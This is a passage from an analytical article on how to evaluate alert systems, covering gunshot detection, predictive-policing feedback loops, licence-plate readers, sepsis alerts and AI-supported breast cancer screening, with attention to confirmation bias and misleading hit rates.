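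SoundThinking argues that most gunfire goes unreported, so the lack of a 911 call is little evidence that an alert was false. It relies on a 2016 Brookings Institution study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, which found that only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call. That study used ShotSpotter data to measure gunfire. If 1,000 alerts led to 124 calls, residents would have reported 12.4% of the shootings if every alert was real, but about half if only 250 were real and all the calls were about those. The low call rate therefore cannot show that unconfirmed alerts are real, because calculating it requires assuming that they are.

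### What the police say in reply

The NYPD does not accept confirmed shootings as a measure of the system. It mainly argues, correctly, that a lack of evidence does not prove that nothing happened. People who fire guns sometimes pick up the casings, revolvers do not eject them, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. Evidence can also emerge days later. The department says the true number of confirmed shootings may be higher for this reason, but it does not track later confirmations, so neither it nor the auditors can say by how much.

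The department also says that alerts bring officers to the scene faster, which matters a great deal to someone who is bleeding. The auditors compared alerts with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire in June 2023 and found that officers arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner for alerts, in 3 minutes and 50 seconds rather than 5 minutes and 28 seconds. The publicly available figures implied a gain of about five minutes, but they compared alerts with 911 calls about all critical incidents, including burglaries and robberies.

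The NYPD reasonably objected that the real gain is larger, because a witness may hesitate before calling. Including the 43 seconds needed to produce an alert, officers arrived 4 minutes and 33 seconds after the bang. The gain is therefore 55 seconds plus however long a witness takes to call 911. If the witness takes two minutes, the alert gets officers there almost three minutes sooner. For the gain to reach the full five minutes, the average call would have to come in more than four minutes after the shooting.

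Response speed is a more useful measure than the contract score because adding false alerts does not automatically improve it. But the average response time covers all alerts, most of them unconfirmed, and a fast response to fireworks helps nobody. The audit does not separately report response times for shootings with a victim, which matter most.

An evaluator has to weigh the benefit against the time spent on the other alerts. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that were unconfirmed or unfounded, or twice that if they went in pairs. The NYPD replied that officers already on patrol respond to the alerts, so no one is called in on overtime. It also argued that their presence deters crime, but conceded that this effect is hard to measure.

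### The auditors' recommendations

The NYPD agreed to two of the audit's five recommendations: to keep pressing the company about areas that miss the 90% target, and to pay the company's invoices on time. Pressing the company could make matters worse, because it can meet the target by sending more alerts.

The NYPD rejected the most important recommendation, which was not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. It said there was no time for one, although the auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. It neither accepted nor rejected the other two recommendations, which were to develop a standard that accounts for unconfirmed alerts and to publish data on alerts, misses, costs and response times. It said it was open to suggestions for a standard but that the auditors had not proposed one. The audit does not contain a replacement formula, such as contract terms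 that penalise both misses and false alerts.

In February 2025 the comptroller declined to register the renewal for procedural reasons. The contract allowed a three-year renewal, but the new version added an option for a fourth year (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement gave the system's average monthly "accuracy rate" for 2024 as 94%, compared with the 90% that the contract requires. This appears to be the contract score. If so, the city cannot use it to work out what share of the alerts were shootings.

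### Chicago and the contracts of 2026

Chicago's inspector general found much the same pattern three years before the New York audit. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

The inspector general also found that for 2.1% of the alerts, officers recorded at least one stop as a direct result. A keyword search found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any particular alert. In a sample of these reports, many officers cited the general number of alerts in the area. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceive and treat people where alerts are frequent.

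Unconfirmed alerts can thus affect policing long after officers have left the scene. If a street has many false alerts, officers may stop more people there, and some of those people will be carrying guns. Finding those guns would make the alerts about the street seem right.

SoundThinking lost its Chicago contract in 2024, but the argument over gunshot detection has continued there. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that voters overwhelmingly backed its return in the November 2026 election, while the mayor was preparing to test a possible replacement. Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

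Other cities are divided. Detroit's council voted five to four in June to renew its ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract had expired by August, but the sensors were still running while the city held new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026). The company's second-quarter revenue fell 8% from a year earlier. SoundThinking's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, attributes most of the fall to contracts that cities had not renewed or were slow to renew.

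On 2 December, Phoenix voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival system. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that, according to an internal police evaluation, FireFLY cut response times in the targeted areas from 18 minutes to 12. That would be a far larger gain than the New York auditors measured, but the police had not yet provided the more recent evaluations Buchanan requested.

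## Do more hits mean that more crime was solved or prevented?

When officers go to a street because of an alert or a crime forecast, they may come across offences that nobody has reported. To judge whether the system helped solve or prevent crime, an evaluator has to separate these offences from crimes the police would have heard about anyway.

### Reported and discovered crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish *discovered* incidents from *reported* ones. Most burglaries are reported, because the victim calls the police. Most recorded drug deals are discovered, because neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to call. Only discovered incidents depend on where the system sends officers. If the police double their patrols on a street, they will probably discover more drug deals there, but residents won't report more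 burglaries.

The division is imperfect because a system can also change what people report, as the gunshot sensors in St. Louis seem to have done, but software that predicts a burglary doesn't cause residents to report one.

### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign and colleagues model it with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one red ball for each crime on record in A and one black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day the force does the following:

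1. It draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. A district with 60% of the records therefore gets 60% of the patrols.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of that district's colour.

The other district may have had just as much crime that day, but nobody was there to record it.

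Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates, so each should get half the patrols. The urn does not tend toward that split. If each district starts with one record, every long-run split is equally likely, including one that sends 95% of patrols to A. If each starts with 100 records, early luck matters less, and A's long-run share will usually lie between 43% and 57%. But a district that starts with too many records will, on average, keep its excess share forever.

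Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is the share of patrols that go to B, then B's expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

When x is 50%, 52.4% of the new records come from B, which matches its share of the crime. But those records raise x, and when x is 52.4%, 54.8% of the new records come from B. Whenever x is between 0% and 100%, B's share of new records is higher than its share of patrols, so x keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol, although it has only slightly more crime than A.

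Concentration can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records and the officer goes out daily, B's share after ten years would be only about 52.5%, which happens to be close to the correct share. Concentration happens much sooner if old records drop out, as they do when software learns only from recent months.

### What the simulations found

Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with figures for Oakland, California, from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The police records listed 609 drug crimes in the city's busiest district, 379 in the second busiest and 7 in a district picked at random. Estimates based on a public health survey put drug use in those districts at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The randomly picked district had about 1% as many recorded drug crimes as the busiest one, but almost two thirds as much estimated drug use.

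In the simulations, each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busiest district should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the third. In both cases, the share the urn assigned it moved towards 100%.

Reported crime limits this effect, because residents of the neglected district keep calling the police. Suppose the force gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight, and both occur in proportion to the true rates λA and λB. District A's long-run share of patrols, x, then satisfies

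x = λA(1 + x) / (λA(1 + x) + λB(2 − x)).

For the two busiest Oakland districts, x is about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. For the busiest district and the random one, x is 66%, compared with the correct 61.0%. So the reports remove most of the error in this model, but this is partly because the model assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere, regardless of how many patrols they see. For drug use, which people rarely report, the version of the model without reports is probably more realistic.

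The same researchers also tested PredPol, a commercial program that assumes a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. They simulated a year of its use 300 times, with the program learning from the previous 180 days of records. When it learned only from discovered incidents, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle near the correct shares.

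These are simulations, and no police force sent its officers out this way. The company behind PredPol has said it did not use the program for drug crime. A burglary forecast should be less affected, because victims usually report burglaries.

### Discounting discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovery less weight the more likely the police were to be in that district. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force then discards each discovery with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols, which is 90% for A and 10% for B. On average it keeps nine discoveries from each district, so the records correctly show equal crime rates.

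In general, the discount, which reported incidents don't need, makes the chance of adding a record x × λA × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × λB × x for B. Both include the factor x(1 − x), so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates, λA and λB, however patrols are divided between A and B.

Discarding data is wasteful. A force could instead keep every discovery and divide each count by the probability of a patrol. In the example, 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 to correct for people's unequal chances of being sampled.

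With the correction, the simulated urns settled near the right shares. PredPol's forecasts still fluctuated, but around the right shares. The correction changes only the records that go into PredPol, so a police force could apply it to software whose inner workings it cannot see.

The method needs a record of how likely officers were to patrol each district each day, and that probability has to be above zero. If officers never visit a district, no weighting can recover what they would have found there. The method also assumes that officers are equally thorough everywhere. If they search more people on each visit to A, they will discover more crime there for that reason alone, and the correction won't remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discoveries don't reflect the true crime rates.

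### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

The urn is an example of *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes what it is meant to predict. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term in a 2020 paper. In their framework, the data depend on which model is in use, whereas machine learning usually assumes that the source of the data stays the same whatever the model predicts. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data doesn't change it.

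A stable model can still be wrong about the world. In the urn example, the forecast that all crime happens in B is stable because it sends every patrol to B, so every new record comes from B. The forecast that all crime happens in A is stable for the same reason. Either forecast would appear perfectly accurate when tested against the new records.

Police can make a correct forecast look wrong by acting on it. If software predicts burglaries on a street and a patrol scares off the burglars, nobody reports a burglary and the forecast counts as a miss. A forecast's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped. An evaluator would learn more by comparing reported crime in places that used the forecast and similar places that did not.

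### Plates, hits and thefts in Mesa

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for licence-plate readers, which are cameras with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles and checks them against a list of stolen or wanted ones. A match, which the police call a *hit*, alerts them. Unlike the number of hits, the number of reported thefts doesn't depend on how many plates the cameras read, because owners report about 90% of vehicle thefts, according to research cited in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2011).

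Their experiment took place in Mesa, Arizona, with a four-car police unit that specialised in vehicle theft. In the first phase, which lasted 30 weeks, they picked 117 short routes that thieves were likely to use. They assigned 45 at random to patrols with plate readers and 45 to patrols by the same officers checking plates by hand, and left 27 with ordinary policing. Officers patrolled each route in the first two groups for about an hour a day on eight days over two weeks. The second phase lasted 18 weeks and used 54 larger zones, 18 in each group.

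| Both phases together | With readers | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Plates checked | 751,534 | 89,530 |
| Hits for stolen vehicles | 21 | 8 |
| Hits for stolen plates | 15 | 0 |
| Arrests for stolen vehicles or plates | 5 | 0 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 14 | 7 |

The readers let the officers check eight times as many plates in the first phase and almost ten times as many in the second. They also produced nearly three times as many stolen-vehicle hits and twice as many recoveries. Because the assignment was random and the officers were the same, the readers almost certainly caused most of this difference. This is good evidence that the readers help police find stolen cars.

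However, each check was less likely to find a stolen vehicle. Officers working by hand found one for every 11,000 plates they checked, compared with one per 36,000 for the readers. The extra plates produced only one more stolen vehicle per 51,000. Officers typing in plates presumably chose cars that looked suspicious, whereas a camera reads every plate. Reading another plate takes almost no effort, so the lower yield did little harm here, but a count of plates checked would exaggerate the benefit.

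The first phase also shows why a comparison group matters for arrests. On routes with readers, officers made four arrests for stolen cars or plates and five for other matters, such as outstanding warrants or crimes they happened to see. On routes without readers, they also made five arrests for other matters. So five of the nine arrests on the routes with readers probably came from having officers there, and crediting the readers with all nine would overstate their effect.

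Manual checks found fewer stolen cars than the readers did, but may have prevented more thefts. The readers did not reduce vehicle theft in either phase. In the first phase, reported thefts on manually checked routes were about 75% lower than on control routes in the two weeks after a patrol, but the effect then faded. Taylor and colleagues suggest that officers checking by hand were easier to notice because they drove slowly through car parks and side streets, while officers with readers tended to make a quick sweep and then park.

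Neither result on theft is very precise. An average route had about one recorded theft every seven weeks, so the 75% fall depends on a handful of cars. On the routes with readers, the figures for the two weeks after a patrol are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half to a near doubling. The experiment could have detected a large effect on theft, but probably not a modest one.

### Other tests of the readers

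Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University ran a second randomised experiment in neighbouring Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia. They randomly assigned half of the places with the most vehicle crime to receive patrols with plate readers, as Carr describes in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*. They found no detectable effect on theft. Their report, *License Plate Recognition Technology Impact Evaluation and Community Assessment*, has a section headed "Efficiency Does Not Equal Effectiveness", which also fits the results in Mesa.

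Both experiments used readers mounted on patrol cars. Most newer systems use fixed cameras that monitor a road all day, and the studies of those are weaker. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* reviews several of these studies. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement could not be distinguished from chance after researchers allowed for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the city expanded its cameras, but the city had started another crime-fighting programme in the same month, so nobody can tell which was responsible. Reason is a libertarian organisation that wants police to get a warrant before they search most plate records, but these objections come largely from the studies themselves.

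Fixed cameras can produce more hits than anyone can follow up. Oakland's cameras issued more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, an account of a police report by the motoring site Guessing Headlights. More than 620,000 of the alerts were for stolen vehicles or plates. This is not a count of stolen cars, because one car can pass many cameras and officers had switched off some stolen-vehicle alerts to reduce the volume. In Piedmont, a small city next to Oakland, fewer than 0.3% of hits became leads for investigators, according to *Automated License Plate Readers* (2021), a report by the Independent Institute, a think tank that opposes the cameras.

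### What counts as solved with a camera?

The camera makers prefer to count solved crimes. Flock Safety, which has about 120,000 cameras across the United States, announced in early 2024 that its technology helped to solve 10% of all reported crime in the country.

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* estimates that the company's police customers solve more than 700,000 crimes a year using its readers, or roughly 10% of reported crime nationwide. The company surveyed its police customers between April and June 2023, kept the answers from 123 agencies whose data were detailed enough, and extrapolated from those to all its customers.

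The survey counted a case if the police attributed it to the cameras. The commentator Richard Hanania quotes the wording, in which police were asked how many arrests could "directly be attributed to the use of a Flock Safety camera". They were also asked for case records, which should have excluded pure guesswork. But a detective who looks up a plate, finds the car and makes an arrest can reasonably attribute that arrest to the camera, even if a witness had already named the suspect. The answers therefore don't show whether the police would have solved the case without the camera. Withholding some alerts could help to establish that.

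The sample was also weak, because forces that use the cameras heavily and track the results were probably more likely to have usable figures. Six academics criticised the study in Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024). One of them, Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas, compared the method to predicting an election by asking your friends.

Two Flock employees wrote the study, with advice from two academics. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later distanced himself from it. "I personally would have done things much differently," he told 404 Media for *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He said that he and his colleague Richard Helfers had joined late and that he had concerns about how the research was framed, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls*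 (2024), a hostile commentary that quotes 404 Media at length. Nhan and Helfers had planned their own statistical study but switched to interviews because the police records were "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful analysis, which is a serious problem for a national estimate built on similar records.

The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in a press release reported by Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety's LPR technology on crime clearance rates* that the company aimed to help solve 25% of reported crime by the end of 2025. By October 2025, Flock Safety (2025) put the share at 15% in its slides, using the same method, and claimed more than 2,800 solved crimes a day.

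The company's next survey makes the 15% very hard to believe. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the technology assisted in 20% of the cases that police cleared in its customers' areas in 2025. It also notes that most reported crimes go unsolved, so the assisted cases would be less than 10% of reported crimes in those areas. Flock estimates that those areas have a little over 40% of the country's crime, which brings the national share down to around 4% at most. Cases that customers helped to solve elsewhere would add something, but probably not enough to reach 15%.

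The wording also changed, from crimes solved to cases that the technology "supported". A rate of 2,800 solved crimes a day is about a million a year. The 2026 survey also gives a total of about a million, but that includes investigations in which officers searched the database and solved nothing.

The 20% figure is based partly on opinion. Agencies that tracked their results gave Flock a count, while the others estimated a percentage. Flock then combined each answer with the agency's official crime figures, so that larger agencies counted for more. This corrects the weighting but doesn't make the officers' guesses more accurate.

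### One small city's records

After the city council in Woodburn, Oregon, suspended the city's Flock cameras, the police reviewed their own files. Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) covers the eight months in which officers could search the system, and shows that the answer depends heavily on what counts as help.

| What counts | Number | Compared with all 1,910 investigations |
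|---|---|---|
| Officers used Flock | 354 | 18.5% |
| The report says that Flock contributed | 81 | 4.2% |
| Flock led directly to an arrest | 16 arrests | 0.8% |

In another 34 investigations, the officer wrote that Flock had not contributed. The remaining 239 reports record no outcome. Leaving out those 239 gives a success rate of 70%.

The totals are low partly because the city had installed only 18 of its 25 planned cameras by mid-July. In the last two full months, officers used Flock in 24% of investigations. The department valued the cameras and listed cases that it thought had suffered since they were turned off. It also reported that crime fell in 2025 but said it did not know whether the cameras had contributed.

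Detectives can raise clearance rates by collecting confessions, although these rates look like a more objective measure. The rates also change for reasons unrelated to cameras. Atlanta police cleared 9.9% of vehicle thefts in 2021, 3.9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. The 2024 low came during a wave of thefts of Kia cars, which had a security flaw. When thefts rise, the clearance rate falls unless the number of solved cases rises as fast.

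Those figures come from Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026), which reports that clearance rates did not meaningfully rise while the number of cameras connected to the city's network grew eightfold. This is evidence against a dramatic improvement. But the report doesn't compare Atlanta with a similar city that added no cameras, so it can't show whether Atlanta's rates would have been lower without them.

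### Did the cameras prevent thefts?

The best evidence on fixed cameras so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), Flock supplied the dates on which agencies switched on their cameras but did not fund the research. Mourtgos and Adams wrote in City Journal that they compared 216 agencies that installed cameras at different times with about 1,800 others in the same population range. In the year after the first camera went live, reported vehicle thefts fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group.

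As with recorded crime in Croydon, issuing more alerts does not by itself improve this result. If cameras deter thieves, fewer stolen cars will drive past them and the number of hits should fall, so an evaluator who counted hits would wrongly conclude that the cameras were failing.

The result is compatible with the earlier experiments. A fall of 11% would have been far too small to detect in Mesa, and a camera that monitors a road all year may deter thieves more than a patrol car that is there for eight hours in total.

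This evidence is less certain than a randomised experiment, because the agencies chose when to install the cameras. A force is most likely to buy them when car theft is unusually bad, so, as in Croydon, part of the fall might have happened without them. Flock says the fall was concentrated in the places with the most theft beforehand. This could be because cameras help most where the problem is worst, or because thefts were returning to normal. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general improvement in those cities a less likely explanation, but does not rule out a local campaign against car theft that happened to include cameras.

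The clearance figures show signs of such campaigns. Clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16%, but the rise began in the months before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams say that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the cameras. If the broader push raised clearances, it may have reduced thefts too.

Taken at face value, the two results also differ greatly in size. Police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts nationally in 2023. In a city with 1,000 vehicle thefts a year and that clearance rate, an 11% drop in thefts would mean 110 fewer thefts, while a 16% rise in clearances would mean about 13 more solved cases. A count of cases solved with the cameras would leave out most of the benefit.

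The findings on recovered cars show most clearly how attribution can mislead. In Flock's 2026 survey, 42% of responding agencies said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Flock presents the working paper by Mourtgos and Adams as consistent with this, but they found no detectable increase in the return of stolen vehicles overall. The typical car that police recovered did come back about six hours sooner. Both results could be right if the cameras were involved in recovering many cars that someone would otherwise have found abandoned a few hours later.

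## Does the same problem arise outside policing?

Hospitals, software companies and social networks also judge their alert systems by what happens after an alert. The evidence used to judge an alert can be strong, such as a pathologist's report on a tissue sample, or weak, such as a customer's silence.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the medical records company Epic Systems to warn staff that a patient may be developing it. Evaluators usually count a warning as correct if the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis during the stay. Lowering the threshold for a warning increases both the number of warnings and the number counted as correct. Including warnings from later in the stay, when sepsis is easier to recognise, also increases both.

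In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Epic's sepsis model uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders them can raise the patient's score. The model may then warn the doctor about a patient who is already receiving treatment.

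To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues scored the model three times at the hospital's own threshold, each time leaving out more of its later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Hit rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

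AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. About 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, so the 5% hit rate in the last row is about what the hospital would have achieved by picking patients at random.

Some of the fall occurs because early predictions are harder, as the records contain less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after the first order. Epic's fell by 0.15, so the doctors' orders may explain only the remaining 0.06. This makes little difference to a hospital, since neither model gave useful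 warning before treatment began.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. The model could help even if it rarely detects sepsis before clinicians do, for example if a warning speeds up treatment that has stalled. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which sepsis patients did not receive antibiotics sooner when the hospital used the model.

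The definition of sepsis can cause a further problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two county emergency departments in 2023, counted a patient as having sepsis only if a measure of organ failure had worsened and staff had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. The doctor's suspicion is therefore both an input to the model and part of the definition of the outcome, which is a form of incorporation bias. An alert could even make its own prediction count as correct. If a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration, and an alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics to be safe, the patient meets the definition without having an infection.

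In the same evaluation, the hit rate depended heavily on the time window. The model issued alerts in 7,183 visits, and the patient had sepsis at some point in 2,253 of them, a hit rate of 31%. When only sepsis within a six-hour window counted, the hit rate was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own records. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four American health systems, but also a low hit rate and many alerts.

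Those figures look much better than the first version's, but they depend on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began. Treating every prediction separately lowered the AUROC to 0.62 and the hit rate from 14.5% to 4%. Counting only scores from before onset also doesn't exclude warnings issued after treatment began, since treatment at Michigan usually began before onset. A high AUROC before onset is therefore weak evidence that the new version identifies patients whom doctors have missed.

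Deaths are a better outcome to measure, as long as the hospital counts them among all its patients. Suppose 100 patients are diagnosed with sepsis and 20 of them die. Alerts then lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in 50 more patients who are only mildly ill, one of whom dies and would have died without the alerts. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 20% to 14%, but the death rate among all patients stays the same because the alerts have saved nobody.

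### When good treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Treatment can also make a correct sepsis alert look wrong, just as a patrol that scares off burglars can make a correct burglary forecast look wrong. If a doctor gives antibiotics early enough after an alert, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for software that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without an appointment. If every flagged patient gets an appointment and this prevents half of the returns, the hit rate, meaning the share of flagged patients who return, falls from 40% to 20%, though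 the software predicts as well as before. If the appointments prevented every return, the hit rate would fall to zero, and a hospital that looked only at the hit rate might switch off a system that was preventing 40 readmissions.

Looking only at flagged patients who did not get an appointment doesn't solve this, because doctors probably had reasons to worry less about them. Feng and colleagues consider two kinds of data that could. In the first, doctors choose who gets an appointment, and the hospital then gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. This correction, the same kind that Ensign and colleagues proposed for patrols, fails if every flagged patient gets an appointment. In the second, the hospital assigns appointments at random, which removes the bias but means that some high-risk patients go without.

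The hospital must also decide what counts as a decline in the model's performance. Feng and colleagues compare three standards: the average accuracy of its predictions, their accuracy within chosen groups of patients, and whether its predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient. The average is the easiest to interpret but can hide a decline in one group. The last is the most sensitive, but an alarm might concern a very small group or a flaw the model had from the start.

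Some biases raise the hit rate instead. A hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the software previously marked as high-risk, and that readmission then counts as a correct prediction. The hit rate of a clinical model in use can therefore be too high or too low, and the records alone may not show which.

Even an unbiased hit rate would not tell a hospital how many patients the alerts help. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, derive the connection for software that makes one prediction per patient. If treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, then

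outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × TP.

Here TP is the number of alerts on patients who would have had the bad outcome without treatment, and ρ is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. If treatment halves the risk, a model with 100 such alerts prevents 50 bad outcomes and a model with 80 prevents 40. But if the first model mostly flags patients who are too ill to save, the second may prevent more. When a patient is already receiving the treatment, the alert changes nothing, so ρ is effectively 1 and the alert prevents no bad outcomes. This is why the early warnings matter so much in the Michigan results.

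### Breast screening and harmless cancers

Breast screening programmes count the cancers they find. They can find more by recalling more women for further tests, but some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it may lead to surgery or radiotherapy the woman didn't need. A biopsy can confirm that she has cancer, but often can't show whether it would ever have harmed her.

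The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10, about 7%, went to a second radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more.

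Radiologists still decided whom to recall. They had instructions to recall women in the software's highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but recalled only 39% of them. The number of cancers found therefore depends on the software's cut-offs and on how readily radiologists recall women.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
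| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The software and the radiologists together were clearly better at picking out women with cancer. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, with 44% less reading. A looser threshold cannot explain these results, because if radiologists had only recalled more borderline cases, most of the added recalls would have been false alarms.

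It is less clear how many of the additional cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the standard group. Each group had three of these early cancers, which often stay harmless. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, and the standard group had six. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the mix of cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and some of those might never have caused symptoms.

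*Interval cancers* offer a better test. Doctors diagnose these between a clear screening result and the next screening, often because the woman has noticed a lump. The software doesn't run during that time, and the women did not know which group they were in. Finding harmless cancers cannot reduce the number of interval cancers, because a harmless cancer would not have caused symptoms. Recalling every woman could reduce that number, so an evaluator also needs to check false alarms, which hardly differed between the groups.

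*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as fewer missed cancers, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

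If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have come to light before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, rather than 11 fewer. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Comparing the two groups at later screenings could help to distinguish cancers found early from those that would never have surfaced. If the software found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at those screenings, especially advanced ones.

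Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, their term for the detection rate, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%.

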